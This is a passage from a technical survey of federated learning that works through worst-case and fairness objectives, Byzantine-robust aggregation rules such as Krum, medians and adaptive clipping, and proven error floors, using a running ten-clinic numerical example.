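| SCAFFOLD | Average | Yes | 87.5 / 75.2 | 81.0 / 62.6 |
| DRFA | Worst case | No | 85.3 / 74.8 | 78.9 / 61.4 |
| SCAFF-PD | Worst case | Yes | 85.6 / 78.2 | 83.7 / 72.7 |
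| DRDM | Worst case | Yes | 95.4 / 91.6 | 93.3 / 86.8 |

SCAFFOLD did better for the worst client than DRFA in all seven settings that Krouka and colleagues report for this dataset, by 0.2 to 3.2 percentage points, even though only DRFA is designed to help that client. Part of what looks like unfairness in FedAvg is therefore client drift, which a better optimiser can remove without changing the training objective. SCAFF-PD, which both corrects for drift and prioritises the worst client, improved that client's result over SCAFFOLD by a further 3 points when clients had equal amounts of data and 10 points when the amounts were unequal.

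DRDM's lead is harder to interpret. It also has the highest average accuracy, about 8 to 10 points above the next-best method in each setting, and switching from average to worst-case loss gives no reason to expect this. More likely, DRDM trained faster and the other methods were further from convergence when the experiment ended. The comparison omits FedDyn with the ordinary average loss, so it cannot show how much of the lead comes from the worst-case goal and how much from the correction. The network's loss is also not convex, so the proof does not apply to it.

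More local steps per round reduced communication but increased computation. DRDM brought its worst client to 85 per cent accuracy in 48 rounds with five local steps per round, and in 25 rounds with thirty. A client that took part in every round would therefore have taken 240 steps in the first case and 750 in the second.

### Clients that never took part

A finished model often goes to clients that took no part in training it, like most of the available phones in the Gboard example. The participation gap is the difference in the model's performance between clients that took part and those that did not.

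AFL's guarantee covers a new client if its data are a mixture of the distributions the model was trained on. The guarantee is more useful because these distributions need not belong to single clients. Mohri and colleagues suggest grouping keyboard data by native language, or by whether the user was typing in a chat, a social app or a web form. The guarantee then covers a new phone whose owner uses the same apps in different proportions, provided people write in each app much as they did in training.

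If the new distribution is not one of the mixtures, the theorem adds a penalty of M times its distance to the nearest mixture. M is the largest possible loss, and the distance is the total difference between the two sets of probabilities, which can be at most 2. The penalty soon makes the bound useless, because the distance ignores how close the values themselves are. If every patient at a new clinic has a reading of 5.1, and nobody recorded 5.1 in training, the distance is 2 and the bound exceeds M, even if many training readings were 5.

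The AFL model may still do well on new clients, or it may do worse than averaging. At θ = 3, a new clinic with any value from 1 to 5 has a loss of at most 2. A clinic at 9 has a loss of 18, compared with 25.9 under averaging at θ = 1.8. A clinic at −3 also has a loss of 18, but its loss under averaging would be only 11.5. Giving more weight to an unusual client helps new clients that differ from the majority in the same direction and hurts those that differ in the opposite direction.

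Two methods from 2020 enlarge the uncertainty set beyond mixtures. *Robust Federated Learning*, by Reisizadeh, Farnia and colleagues (2020), considers devices that distort their inputs, such as cameras with different brightness, contrast or blur. It models the distortion as an affine shift, which turns an input x into Sx + d, where S is a matrix and d a vector. All the images from one device undergo the same shift. Their algorithm, FedRobust, minimises

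(1/n) · Σ max over Sᵢ and dᵢ of [Lᵢ(θ; Sᵢ, dᵢ) − c‖Sᵢ − I‖² − c‖dᵢ‖²]

where Lᵢ(θ; Sᵢ, dᵢ) is client i's loss on its shifted inputs, and I is the matrix that leaves an input unchanged. The constant c makes large shifts expensive, so the maximum looks for a small shift that does a lot of harm. Each client repeatedly adjusts its own S and d to raise its loss and its copy of θ to lower it. The server averages only the θs, so the shifts never leave the clients.

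FedRobust and AFL protect against different things. FedRobust gives every client the same weight, so it does not help a client whose ordinary loss is high. It also changes the inputs while keeping the labels, which suits covariate shift. It does not model a region where a disease is more common or where doctors define it differently.

Reisizadeh and colleagues report an improvement over FedAvg of up to 54 per cent. This is the largest gap in test accuracy across several networks and strengths of shift on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They simulated ten clients with 5,000 training images each and gave every client a random affine shift. For testing, they ran 100 steps of an optimiser to find a shift that raised the loss as much as possible within a limit. The variances they state imply that the training shifts had a typical size of about 0.55 for both S − I and d, and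 the test limits were of the same order. The FedAvg model had therefore trained on shifts of about this size, but not on shifts chosen to raise its loss.

The comparison shows that FedRobust works against the threat it was designed for. A new phone's camera does not deliberately mislead the model, so these results are not grounds for expecting a 54 per cent gain there. Client drift did not contribute to the gap, because FedAvg averaged after every gradient step in these tests. FedRobust also outperformed two standard forms of adversarial training, which perturb each image separately, in most of the tests.

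Sadeghi, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning while Respecting Privacy and Robustness to Distributional Uncertainties and Adversarial Data*, allow any change to the data that is small on average. They measure change by the Wasserstein distance, the least average cost of moving one set of examples to match another. If the cost is the distance moved, the clinic at 5.1 is only 0.1 from a clinic at 5. The uncertainty set contains every distribution within Wasserstein distance ρ of the clients' data. Here ρ is the limit on change, not the strength of the FedProx penalty as before.

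Searching all such distributions directly is impossible, but a duality theorem reduces the search to one example at a time. Each client moves each example z to the point ζ that maximises the loss at ζ minus a multiplier times the penalty for moving there. In practice, the client takes a single gradient step towards this maximum. It then computes the gradient of the loss on the moved examples and sends it to the server, which updates both the model and the multiplier.

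This kind of set protects against small changes everywhere, but not against neglect of a few clients. For the ten clinics, suppose the penalty for moving a data point is p times the squared distance it moves, where p must be above ½ for the maximum to exist. Each clinic's worst-case loss is then its ordinary loss multiplied by 2p/(2p − 1). This factor is the same for all ten, so the best θ is still 1.8 and the two clinics that hold 5 are no better off. To protect against both small changes and neglect, a server needs to combine this kind of set with AFL's weights.

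None of these experiments measures the participation gap on real clients. Mohri and colleagues test on new examples from the groups they trained on, Krouka and colleagues report the worst of the 30 clients in their training pool, and Reisizadeh and colleagues create the new conditions artificially. A direct test would leave whole hospitals or phones out of training and compare their results with those of the participants. Research on domain generalisation, which aims for models that work on unseen kinds of data, tests this way, training on some domains and holding out another. Without such a test, a high score for the worst participant is weak evidence that the model will work for clients outside the training pool.

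### Clients with very little data

AFL takes the maximum over client losses without regard to how much data each loss is based on. Zhang, Malekmohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional Fairness in Federated Learning*, object that a client with few examples may have a measured loss far from its true one. If that client has the highest measured loss, its sampling error affects the whole model. They report seeing this in their experiments.

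A change to the ten-clinic example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose nine clinics have 100 patients each, with seven holding the value 1 and two holding 5. The tenth clinic also has a true value of 1, but it has measured only one patient, whose reading happened to be 9. AFL now gives 5, halfway between 1 and 9, instead of 3. The loss at each clinic that holds 1 rises from 2 to 8, and it is just as high for future patients at the tenth clinic. Averaging weighted by number of patients gives 1.9, which the odd reading hardly affects.

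Mohri and colleagues anticipate the problem, since their margin for error grows as the number of examples behind the weights shrinks. One of their remedies is to group similar clients until each group has enough data. This works if someone knows which clients are similar, for instance from the language of the phone. Their other remedy subtracts from the objective a multiple of

χ² = Σ (λₖ − mₖ/m)² / (mₖ/m)

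which measures how far the weights depart from the clients' shares of the data. Suppose the maximum wants to put half of all the weight on one group and leave the rest in proportion. For the two clinics that hold 5, with 200 of the 901 patients, χ² is about 0.45. For the clinic with one patient it is about 225. A moderate multiple therefore lets the two clinics gain influence and stops the single patient from doing so.

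Other objectives lie between the average and the maximum. Zhang and colleagues show that several of them amount to FedAvg with weights that depend on the losses. In q-fair federated learning, client i's weight is proportional to pᵢLᵢ^q, where pᵢ is its usual weight, such as its share of the data. Setting q = 0 gives FedAvg, and a very large q approaches AFL. Tilted empirical risk minimisation uses pᵢe^(αLᵢ) instead, where α serves the same purpose as q. Their own method, PropFair, uses pᵢ/(C − Lᵢ), where C is a constant larger than the losses, so a client's weight grows steeply as its loss approaches C.

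For the original ten clinics with equal weights, q = 1 gives θ = 2.55. The loss is 1.19 at eight clinics and 3.01 at the other two, and the average is 1.56, between the 1.28 of plain averaging and the 2 of AFL. Raising q to 3 gives θ = 2.80. Calculation cannot determine which of these is right, because the choice depends on how much more loss one would accept at the eight clinics to reduce the loss at the other two.

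The intermediate objectives also limit the effect of the odd reading. With q = 1 and clinics weighted by number of patients, the model settles at 2.62, because the tenth clinic's starting weight of 1/901 is too small for its high loss to offset. But the server would receive the same numbers if the single patient were typical and the tenth clinic's true value were 9. In that case, the model's loss on that clinic would be 20.4, whereas AFL would have reduced it to 8.

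## Robust aggregation: how the rules limit a corrupted client

Worst-case training gives more weight to clients with high losses, which is the wrong response if a loss is high because the client's data are corrupted. Robust aggregation does roughly the opposite, limiting the influence of updates that lie far from the rest. The only change to a round is that the server combines the clients' gradients with a rule other than the mean.

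### One client can put the mean anywhere

A Byzantine client that knows the other updates can give the mean any value, as in the earlier example of the clinic that sent 987. Without that knowledge, it can still shift the mean by any amount c by adding nc to its own update, where n is the number of clients. Having more honest clients gives little protection, because for the same shift, a corrupted client among a thousand only has to add a number a hundred times as large as it would among ten.

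Suppose the two clinics that used to report 5 now report 101, while the other eight still report 1. The mean rises to 21. The median is 1, and so is the mean of the six numbers left after the server removes the two lowest and the two highest. If the two clinics reported a million each, the mean would be about 200,000 and the other two results would still be 1.

In training, each clinic sends the server the gradient θ − a instead of its number a. Applying any of the five rules below to the gradients gives θ minus the rule's result for the numbers. Training therefore settles at that result, so the examples can use the numbers directly.

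### Five rules, step by step

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. The server sorts the n values that the clients sent for that parameter and takes the middle one. With several parameters, this can produce a zero update even when no client sent one. If three clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the mean is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), but the median of every coordinate is 0, so the model does not change.

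The trimmed mean also sorts the values for each parameter, removes the f largest and f smallest, and averages the rest. It uses more of the honest data than the median does, but the server has to choose f. With f = 1 in the clinic example, one of the 101s remains and the result is 13.5.

Krum returns one client's update unchanged and discards the others. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes the selection rule: the server adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and returns the update with the smallest total. With ten clinics and f = 2, each total covers six neighbours. A clinic that reports 1 has seven others exactly like it, so its total is 0. A clinic that reports 101 has one neighbour at distance 0 and five at distance 100, so its total is 5 × 100² = 50,000, and Krum returns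 1.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the updates. Because the distances are not squared, an update's pull does not grow with its distance. At any point between 1 and 101, eight clinics pull the estimate down and two pull it up, so the result is 1. For the three clients with one non-zero entry each, the geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the mean. No general formula gives the geometric median, but repeated averaging approaches it. Each pass takes a mean that weights each update by one divided by its distance from the previous estimate. Starting from the mean, 21, the weights are 1/20 for the clinics that report 1 and 1/80 for the other two, and three passes give 6.9, 2.5 and 1.4.

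Centred clipping starts from a guess v and computes

v + (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

where xᵢ is client i's update and τ is a radius. An update within τ of the guess counts in full. One that lies further away counts as if it lay at distance τ in the same direction. With v = 0 and τ = 2, the result is 1.2. If the server repeats the step from each new result, it ends at 1.5, where the two corrupted clinics' pull of 2 each balances the eight honest clinics' pull of 0.5 each. Reporting larger numbers gains the corrupted clinics nothing, but their pull never disappears.

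Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* that this bias grows with the share of corrupted clients and with the spread of the honest updates. Their alternative, the truncated-quadratic rule, gives no weight to an update further than τ from the current estimate. From the same start, it yields 0.8, then 0.96, and approaches 1. However, it also ignores an honest clinic whose update falls outside that radius.

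### What κ measures

The robustness coefficient κ makes it possible to compare such different rules. Let R be a rule, and for any set S of n − f clients let x̄ be the average of their updates. In the definition that Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) use in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*, R is (f, κ)-robust if, for all possible updates and every such set S,

‖R(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ · (1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖², summed over the clients i in S

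The server cannot identify the honest clients, so the condition must hold for every set that might be the honest one. Whichever f clients are corrupted and whatever they send, the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average is at most κ times the honest spread. If the honest clients all send the same value, the rule must return that value. If their spread is at most G², the output lies within √κ · G of their average. The mean does not satisfy the condition for any finite κ when f is 1 or more.

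This guarantee covers a single round. The error may point in the same direction every round, which would lead to an error floor over a whole training run.

Allouah and colleagues recall an earlier result that κ cannot be smaller than f/(n − 2f). The original ten clinics, where eight report 1, two report 5, and f is 2, show why. If the two that report 5 are corrupted, the eight honest clinics agree, so the rule must return 1. But the server would receive the same ten numbers if those two were honest and two of the clinics that report 1 were corrupted. The honest numbers would then be six 1s and two 5s, with an average of 2 and a spread of 3. The rule would still return 1, which has a squared error of 1, so κ must be at least 1/3, which is 2/(10 − 4). With four corrupted clinics the minimum is 2, and once half the clients are corrupted no guarantee is possible.

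The table compares the rules for n = 10 and f = 2, using the formulas for κ that Wang and colleagues list.

| Rule | Result for eight 1s and two 101s | Proven upper bound on κ | What the server must choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 21 | None | Nothing |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1 | 7.1 | Nothing |
| Trimmed mean | 1 | 2.7 | f |
| Krum | 1 | 8 | f |
| Geometric median | 1 | 7.1 | Nothing |
| Centred clipping | 1.5 with τ = 2 | 4 | τ |

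All the bounds are well above 1/3, but they give the largest error the proofs allow, not the error to expect. The bound for centred clipping also requires the right radius, which depends on the spread among the honest clinics and on how far the guess is from their average. The server can only estimate both. With a fixed radius of 2, the bound fails when the eight honest clinics agree exactly, because the result is still off by 0.5.

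### Why honest differences weaken every rule

As f shrinks to zero, the bound for the trimmed mean also goes to zero, because the rule becomes the plain mean. The bounds for the two medians go to 4, and the bound for Krum goes to 6. Krum and the medians can miss the honest clients' average even when no client is corrupted. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example in which an odd number of clients alternately hold −1 and 1. The average is close to 0, but Krum and both medians return −1 or 1.

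The same thing happens in training. Karimireddy and colleagues used 20 honest clients to train a model on handwritten digits with very unequal class sizes. With the geometric median, accuracy was 98.6 per cent when all clients had similar data and 82.6 per cent when they did not. The researchers say that accuracy below 90 per cent on these data means the model has learned only the two or three largest classes.

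A corrupted client can exploit the differences between honest clients by copying one honest client's updates. No filter can pick out the copies as outliers, since each is identical to an honest update. In another experiment, five of 25 clients all copied the same client, which made that client look more typical than it was. When all clients had similar data, Krum reached 90.4 per cent and the coordinate-wise median 90.8 per cent, but when the data differed, they fell to 37.3 and 64.3 per cent.

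Since the error bound is κ times the honest spread, one remedy is to reduce the spread before applying the rule. Bucketing does this in three steps:

1. The server shuffles the updates.
2. It divides them into buckets of s updates each and averages every bucket.
3. It applies the robust rule to the bucket averages.

In the example with −1 and 1, about half of all buckets of two average to 0, so the median of the buckets is usually 0. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that bucketing divides the expected squared difference between honest inputs by s. But one corrupted update corrupts its bucket's average, so the corrupted share can rise by a factor of s. Suppose three of the ten clinics report 101 and s is 2. The ordinary median is still 1. But in two rounds out of three, the three clinics land in different buckets, so three of the five bucket averages are 51 and the median of the five is also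 51.

Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates closest to it, including itself, and passes all n averages to the aggregation rule. If eight clinics send 1 and two corrupted clinics send 101, each average covers eight updates. The eight updates at 1 don't change, while each update at 101 is averaged with the other 101 and six 1s, and so moves to 26. Mixing therefore reduces the distance between the two groups from 100 to 25 before the median or Krum is applied.

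The benefit of mixing depends on how many clients are corrupted. By the formula that Allouah and colleagues quote, with one corrupted client in a hundred, mixing lowers the bound on κ for the geometric median from 4.1 to 0.16. With two in ten, the bound after mixing is 5.6, which is better than either median or Krum without mixing but worse than the trimmed mean without mixing, at 2.7. Mixing also shrinks differences between honest clients that should affect the result. Suppose all ten clinics are honest, with eight reporting 1 and two reporting 5. If the server assumes f = 2, mixing turns each 5 into 2. The spread drops from 2.56 to 0.16, but the median stays at 1 and the mean falls from 1.8, the correct answer, to 1.2.

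Wang and colleagues tested both techniques on handwritten digits with 20 clients. Rules combined with bucketing failed once more than four clients were corrupted. With six corrupted clients, mixing helped most rules at moderate heterogeneity, but they failed when more than 80 per cent of the images were distributed to clients in order of label. In that range, more of the updates closest to an honest client's own are corrupted.

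### Noise and momentum

Clients usually compute each gradient on a small random batch, so even clients with identical data send different updates. A corrupted client can hide a small shift inside this noise. The shift does little harm in any one round, but Karimireddy and colleagues note that such shifts add up over many rounds and have broken most earlier defences.

Momentum makes them easier to detect. Instead of its latest gradient gᵢ, each client sends a running average:

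mᵢ ← βmᵢ + (1 − β)gᵢ

Averaging over the rounds cancels part of the noise but leaves a constant shift in place. If the noise is independent between rounds and θ changes slowly, momentum multiplies the variance of the noise by (1 − β)/(1 + β). With β = 0.99, the standard deviation falls to about a fourteenth of its original value. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and a corrupted client always adds 0.5. The noise would hide this shift in a single round of plain gradients, but in the running averages the shift is about seven times the standard deviation of the remaining noise.

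A large β also makes the average lag behind as the model moves. Momentum does not reduce heterogeneity, because a lasting difference between two hospitals is as constant as an attack. In the convergence bound that Wang and colleagues use, the noise term shrinks as training continues, but a term proportional to κG² remains.

Some noise is harder to average out. Tao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails*, study heavy-tailed noise, which makes gradients occasionally enormous, so that their variance may be infinite. Honest clients produce such gradients too, and a rule that relies on most updates being close to normal cannot remove them all. On CIFAR-10, heavy-tailed noise lowered accuracy from 46.4 to 39.1 per cent for the geometric median with mixing, and from 56.5 to 46.9 per cent for Krum with mixing.

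Tao and colleagues have each client clip its gradient before adding it to the running average. The server then takes a step of fixed length in the direction of the robust aggregate. They prove that this method converges to within an error set by κ and the heterogeneity, with high probability and not only on average. This matters when a large model can be trained only once, because a bound on the average still allows a single run to do much worse.

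### From the geometric median to adaptive clipping

In 2019, Pillutla and colleagues gave an early demonstration of robust aggregation using the geometric median. They simulated 1,000 devices that each held one person's handwritten characters, and 628 that each held one role from Shakespeare's plays. In some runs, the corrupted devices trained on colour-inverted images or reversed text. In others, they sent updates designed to reverse the sign of the mean.

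FedAvg diverged against the designed updates in all but one setting, a language model with only 1 per cent corruption, while the geometric median continued to learn. The difference was small against corrupted data. The geometric median helped a linear model but did about as well as FedAvg for the two neural networks. The paper's convergence proof assumes that all devices have the same data distribution and that the model is a least-squares fit, so it does not cover the neural networks or the differences between writers.

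Later work tried to cope with stronger heterogeneity. Researchers had noticed that rules often did better if the server first shortened any gradient longer than a fixed threshold to that length. Allouah and colleagues prove that a rule loses (f, κ)-robustness when the threshold is fixed. If all honest clients send 10 and the threshold is 2, every update becomes 2 and the result is off by 8, although the honest spread is zero. In their tests on handwritten digits, a threshold of 2 was the best of the four tried when three of 15 clients were corrupted, but its accuracy fell below 50 per cent with four corrupted clients.

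Adaptive Robust Clipping (ARC) sets the threshold from the gradients received in each round. The server ranks them by length and shortens the k longest to the length of the next longest, where k is 2(f/n)(n − f), rounded down. With ten clinics and f = 2, k is 3. If two clinics report 101 and θ is 0, two gradients have length 101 and the other eight have length 1. After clipping, all ten have length 1. The server then applies mixing and a robust rule as before.

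Allouah and colleagues tested ARC against five attacks, including reversed gradients and flipped labels, and report the lowest score over the five. The digits experiment had ten honest clients. A smaller Dirichlet parameter means more uneven class proportions.

| Data and corruption | Heterogeneity | Without ARC (% accuracy) | With ARC (% accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1 of 11 clients | Dirichlet 0.1 | Below 65 | Just below 98 |
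| Digits, 1 of 11 clients | Extreme | About 15 | Above 85 |
| Digits, 7 of 17 clients | Dirichlet 0.5 | Below 40 | Above 80 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 of 17 clients, trimmed mean | Dirichlet 0.2 | 51.6 | 67.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 of 17 clients, geometric median | Dirichlet 0.075 | 16.0 | 60.0 |

The first three rows describe both the trimmed mean and the geometric median. With no corrupted clients, averaging reached 76.5 per cent on CIFAR-10 at a parameter of 0.2 and 70 per cent at 0.075. ARC made little difference when heterogeneity was mild and few clients were corrupted.

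These gains are surprising because ARC slightly weakens the proven guarantee: it can add up to 2f/(n − 2f) to κ. The researchers attribute the improvement to the model's initialisation. With ARC, the aggregate is never longer than the longest honest gradient, so corrupted clients cannot push a well-initialised model far off course. The advantage shrank as the researchers multiplied the usual starting parameters by larger factors. At a factor of five it was gone, and training without any corrupted clients also did badly.

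However, these scores somewhat overstate the accuracy achievable in practice, because each is the highest reached at any time during training. A server without clean test data could not determine when to stop.

### Two newer methods

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025) presents FedLAW, a method that learns how much weight to give each client. FedLAW uses the same weighted sum of losses as AFL, the worst-case method, but chooses both the weights and the model to minimize it. It therefore tends to reduce the weight of a client with a high loss, whereas AFL increases it. No weight may exceed a cap, and only a limited number may differ from zero. In the original clinic example, if FedLAW must set two weights to zero, its objective is lowest when it drops the two clinics that report 5 and sets θ to 1, whereas AFL sets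 θ to 3.

Each FedLAW step takes two exchanges with the clients. The server first collects gradients and combines them using the current client weights to build a trial model. It sends this model to the clients, which return their losses and gradients on it. The server then raises the weight of clients whose gradients agree with the common direction, lowers the weight of those with high losses, and sets the smallest weights to zero. Finally, it updates the real model.

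Parsa and colleagues simulated 200 clients, of which 10 to 40 per cent were corrupted. They assigned 60 per cent (milder heterogeneity) or 90 per cent (stronger heterogeneity) of the images of each class to one group of clients. The attacks were flipped labels, reversed gradients, a backdoor (planted behaviour that appears only on chosen inputs), a combined attack and small shifts hidden in the noise. On CIFAR-10 with flipped labels, 40 per cent corruption and milder heterogeneity, FedLAW reached 70.5 per cent accuracy. The next best method, Bulyan, which selects updates with Krum and then combines them with a median, reached 62.2 per cent. With reversed gradients and stronger heterogeneity, FedLAW's lead was smaller, at 59.4 against 56.2 per cent. Against the small hidden shifts, FedLAW only matched the best of the other methods.

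The resilience proof assumes that no corrupted gradient is longer than the longest honest one. Parsa and colleagues say a server can enforce this by clipping, but the server must then choose a threshold, which is the difficulty ARC was meant to remove.

Wang and colleagues tested the truncated-quadratic rule under six attacks: random noise, small hidden shifts, flipped bits, flipped labels, copying an honest client, and manipulating the direction of the aggregate.

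One experiment simulated 20 clients for handwritten digits and distributed a set share of the images in order of their labels. A larger share made the clients' data more heterogeneous. With six corrupted clients and a share of 50 per cent, the new rule's lowest score over the six attacks was 93.4 per cent, compared with 86.8 for the coordinate-wise median, 75.4 for the trimmed mean and 9.6 for the geometric median. At a share of 70 per cent, the new rule still scored at least 92.1 per cent, while the coordinate-wise median fell to 9.2. On CIFAR-10, with four of 25 clients corrupted and a share of 40 per cent, the lowest scores were 68.2 per cent for the new rule and 53.3 for the geometric median, the next best.

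The choice of attacks helps explain this lead. Wang and colleagues enlarged the direction attack until its updates were longer than the honest ones, and a rule that discards distant updates works well against that. When corrupted clients stayed close to the honest ones, by copying or small shifts, a rule equivalent to centred clipping did 2 to 3 points better on digits at a share of 70 per cent.

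Neither study compares its method with the other's or with ARC, and the two divide the data differently, so their scores can't be used to tell which method is best. The scores also cover only the attacks the researchers tried, whereas κ covers every message a corrupted client could send. An attacker who knows the rule may find a more damaging attack than those tested.

### Choosing f

The trimmed mean, Krum, mixing and ARC all need a value for f, which the server rarely knows. Guessing too low lets corrupted updates through, as happened when the trimmed mean came out at 13.5, while guessing too high reduces accuracy. With ten clients, planning for four corrupted ones instead of two raises the smallest possible κ from 1/3 to 2, even if only two are corrupted.

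Wang and colleagues suggest setting f, the assumed number of corrupted clients, to the largest value a rule can tolerate, which is just under half of the clients. Their own rule scored about as well with this value as with the true number, but the trimmed mean and Krum did poorly under some attacks. The two medians don't use f, although their guarantees still depend on how many clients are corrupted.

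### Rules that need to see each update

Secure aggregation lets the server see only sums of client updates, but rules that sort values, measure distances between clients or rank gradients by length need the individual updates. FedLAW also needs each client's loss. To use one of these rules, a server must either give up secure aggregation's protection or find another way to make the comparison.

The geometric median is easier to compute while keeping individual updates secret, because each pass is a weighted mean. In Pillutla and colleagues' method, the server sends its current estimate to the devices. Each device calculates its weight from the distance between its update and the estimate, and secure aggregation returns only the weighted sum and the total weight. Three passes per round were enough in their experiments.

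The method is vulnerable because each device reports its own weight, so even corrupted clients must carry out the aggregation faithfully. In the clinic example, an honest calculation gives a clinic at 101 a weight of 1/80 in the first pass. If the clinic claims a weight of 1,000 instead, the estimate moves almost to 101, and the server receives only a total that looks plausible. Pillutla and colleagues suggest that secure hardware on the devices could force them to calculate the weights correctly.

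Bucketing offers a different compromise if the server runs secure aggregation separately within each bucket. The server can then apply any rule to the bucket averages without seeing any single client's update. Larger buckets hide each client better but leave fewer averages free of corrupted updates. If ten clinics are split at random into two buckets of five, two corrupted clinics will land in different buckets more than half the time, corrupting both averages.

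## Why no rule can fully separate unusual clients from corrupted ones

Even with full access to every update, a server cannot always tell an unusual client from a corrupted one. No aggregation rule can remove this limit, because the server sometimes lacks the information needed to distinguish them. Researchers have proved how much error no method can avoid as a result, and how large a share of corrupted clients makes any guarantee impossible.

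### Two explanations for the same messages

Suppose the server knows that at most two of the ten clinics are corrupted. As before, eight report 1 and two report 5, so the right answer is 1.8 if no clinic is corrupted and 1 if the two that report 5 are. The reports are the same in both cases, so any fixed rule gives the same θ. Since the right answers are 0.8 apart, θ must be at least 0.4 away from one of them. Choosing 1.4 makes the error 0.4 in both cases, and any other choice makes it larger in one of them.

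The argument has three premises:

1. Corrupted clients send exactly what honest clients with other data would send.
2. The right answer depends on which clients are honest.
3. The server has no information besides the messages.

More rounds of training do not help, because a corrupted clinic can pick the number 5 and then follow the protocol, answering each model θ with the gradient θ − 5. After a thousand rounds, the server has still learned only that this clinic's number is 5. Choosing at random does not help either. A server that tosses a coin to choose between 1 and 1.8 has an average squared error of 0.32, compared with 0.16 if it always chooses 1.4.

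A third possible explanation is that two of the clinics that report 1 are corrupted, in which case the honest average is 2. This widens the range of possible right answers to between 1 and 2, so the smallest error a rule can guarantee is 0.5, which it achieves at θ = 1.5. An error of 0.5 puts the average honest loss ½ × 0.5² = 0.125 above its minimum.

The problem arises even when the clinics don't form two separate groups. Suppose ten clinics hold the values 1 to 10, one each. If the two highest values are corrupted, the correct average is 4.5, and if the two lowest are, it is 6.5. The ten values are the same in both cases, so any rule is off by at least 1 in one of them.

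### An error floor that more training cannot lower

Karimireddy and colleagues, in their work on bucketing, proved that this dilemma limits every training method when the honest gradients have a spread of at most G². For any method, there are n clients, at most f of them corrupted, for which the final average honest loss is above its minimum by at least a constant times (f/n) · G²/μ. Here μ again measures how fast the average loss rises away from its minimum. For the same clients, the squared length of the honest gradient at the final model is at least a constant times (f/n) · G².

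This error floor does not depend on the number of rounds. It depends on the number of clients only through the corrupted share f/n, so recruiting more clients does not help if the share stays the same. Halving the share halves the floor, and halving G cuts it to a quarter. Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that robust aggregation with momentum can reach an error of the same order, which no method can improve on in general.

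*Robust Distributed Learning* gives a constant and lets the spread grow with the slope, as (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity allows. With f above 0 and below n/2, a method can guarantee an excess loss of at most ε only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²)  and  ε ≥ (1/8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

With ten clients, two of them corrupted, and B = 0, the second condition gives ε ≥ G²/(24μ). If the two clinics that report 5 are honest and two of those that report 1 are corrupted, the honest spread is 3, so G² must be at least 3. With μ = 1, the bound is 3/24 = 0.125, exactly the excess loss found earlier. The two values match because the proof uses the same arrangement. The losses of f clients have their minimum at one point, everyone else's have theirs at another, and the corrupted clients can be either those f or f of the rest.

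### Why the breakdown point can be below one half

If half of the clients are corrupted, they can present a complete alternative to what the honest half sends, and the server has no majority to follow. Before this theorem, the known limit on the corrupted fraction was therefore one half. When B is above zero, the limit is lower, because a majority of clients may contribute little on the point in dispute.

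The proof shows this by making some losses steeper than others. Suppose that six clinics hold 1 and have nearly flat losses, with steepness ⅓, perhaps because they rarely see the condition that θ describes. Four other clinics have losses with steepness 3, and two of them hold 1 while two hold 5. If the two clinics at 5 are corrupted, the best θ is 1. If the two steep clinics at 1 are corrupted instead, the best θ is (2 × 3 × 5 + 6 × ⅓ × 1)/8 = 4. Any rule is off by at least 1.5 in one of these cases, compared with 0.5 when all the losses are equally steep, so its excess loss is at least 1.125. These losses satisfy the dissimilarity condition with G² = 9 and B² = 2, for which the bound G²/(8μ) also gives 1.125.

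Now suppose the six losses are flat, so these clinics' data fit 1 and 5 equally well. The server has to choose between the two honest steep clinics and the two corrupted ones, even though eight of the ten clinics are honest. If the average honest gradient is g, the two honest steep clinics have gradient 4g and the six flat ones have gradient 0. The spread is (2 × 9g² + 6 × g²)/8 = 3g², so B² = 3. The breakdown point is then 1/(2 + 3) = 1/5, which equals the corrupted share. In general, if only f of the n − f honest clients have data that bear on a parameter, B² is (n − 2f)/f, and rearranging this gives f/n = 1/(2 + B²).

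At that point the error has no limit. The proof gives the six losses a very slight slope and moves the two candidate answers further apart as that slope shrinks. With G = 1 and μ = 1, the answers can be 10 apart at a slope of 1/2,400 and 100 apart at a slope of 1/240,000.

| B² | Breakdown point | Least excess loss a method can guarantee, n = 10 and f = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | G²/(24μ) |
| 1 | 1/3 | G²/(16μ) |
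| 2 | 1/4 | G²/(8μ) |
| 3 | 1/5 | No guarantee |

The general formula for convex losses, B² = 2L_max/μ − 1, often gives a much larger B². If the largest curvature of any client's loss is ten times the smallest curvature of the average loss, B² is 19 and the breakdown point is 1/21, less than 5 per cent. A particular dataset may satisfy the condition with a smaller B².

### How close a robust rule can come

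A robust rule makes progress as long as its error is shorter than the gradient it is trying to estimate. Let R be the rule's output and L the rate at which the average honest gradient changes. With a step size of 1/L, one step changes the average honest loss by at most

(1/2L) · (‖R − ∇F_H(θ)‖² − ‖∇F_H(θ)‖²)

By the definition of κ, the squared error ‖R − ∇F_H(θ)‖² is at most κ times the honest spread, and so at most κG² + κB²‖∇F_H(θ)‖². The loss therefore keeps falling until

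‖∇F_H(θ)‖² ≤ κG²/(1 − κB²)

This is the method's error floor. If κB² reaches 1, the permitted error is at least as large as the gradient, however steep the loss is, and the proof no longer guarantees any progress.

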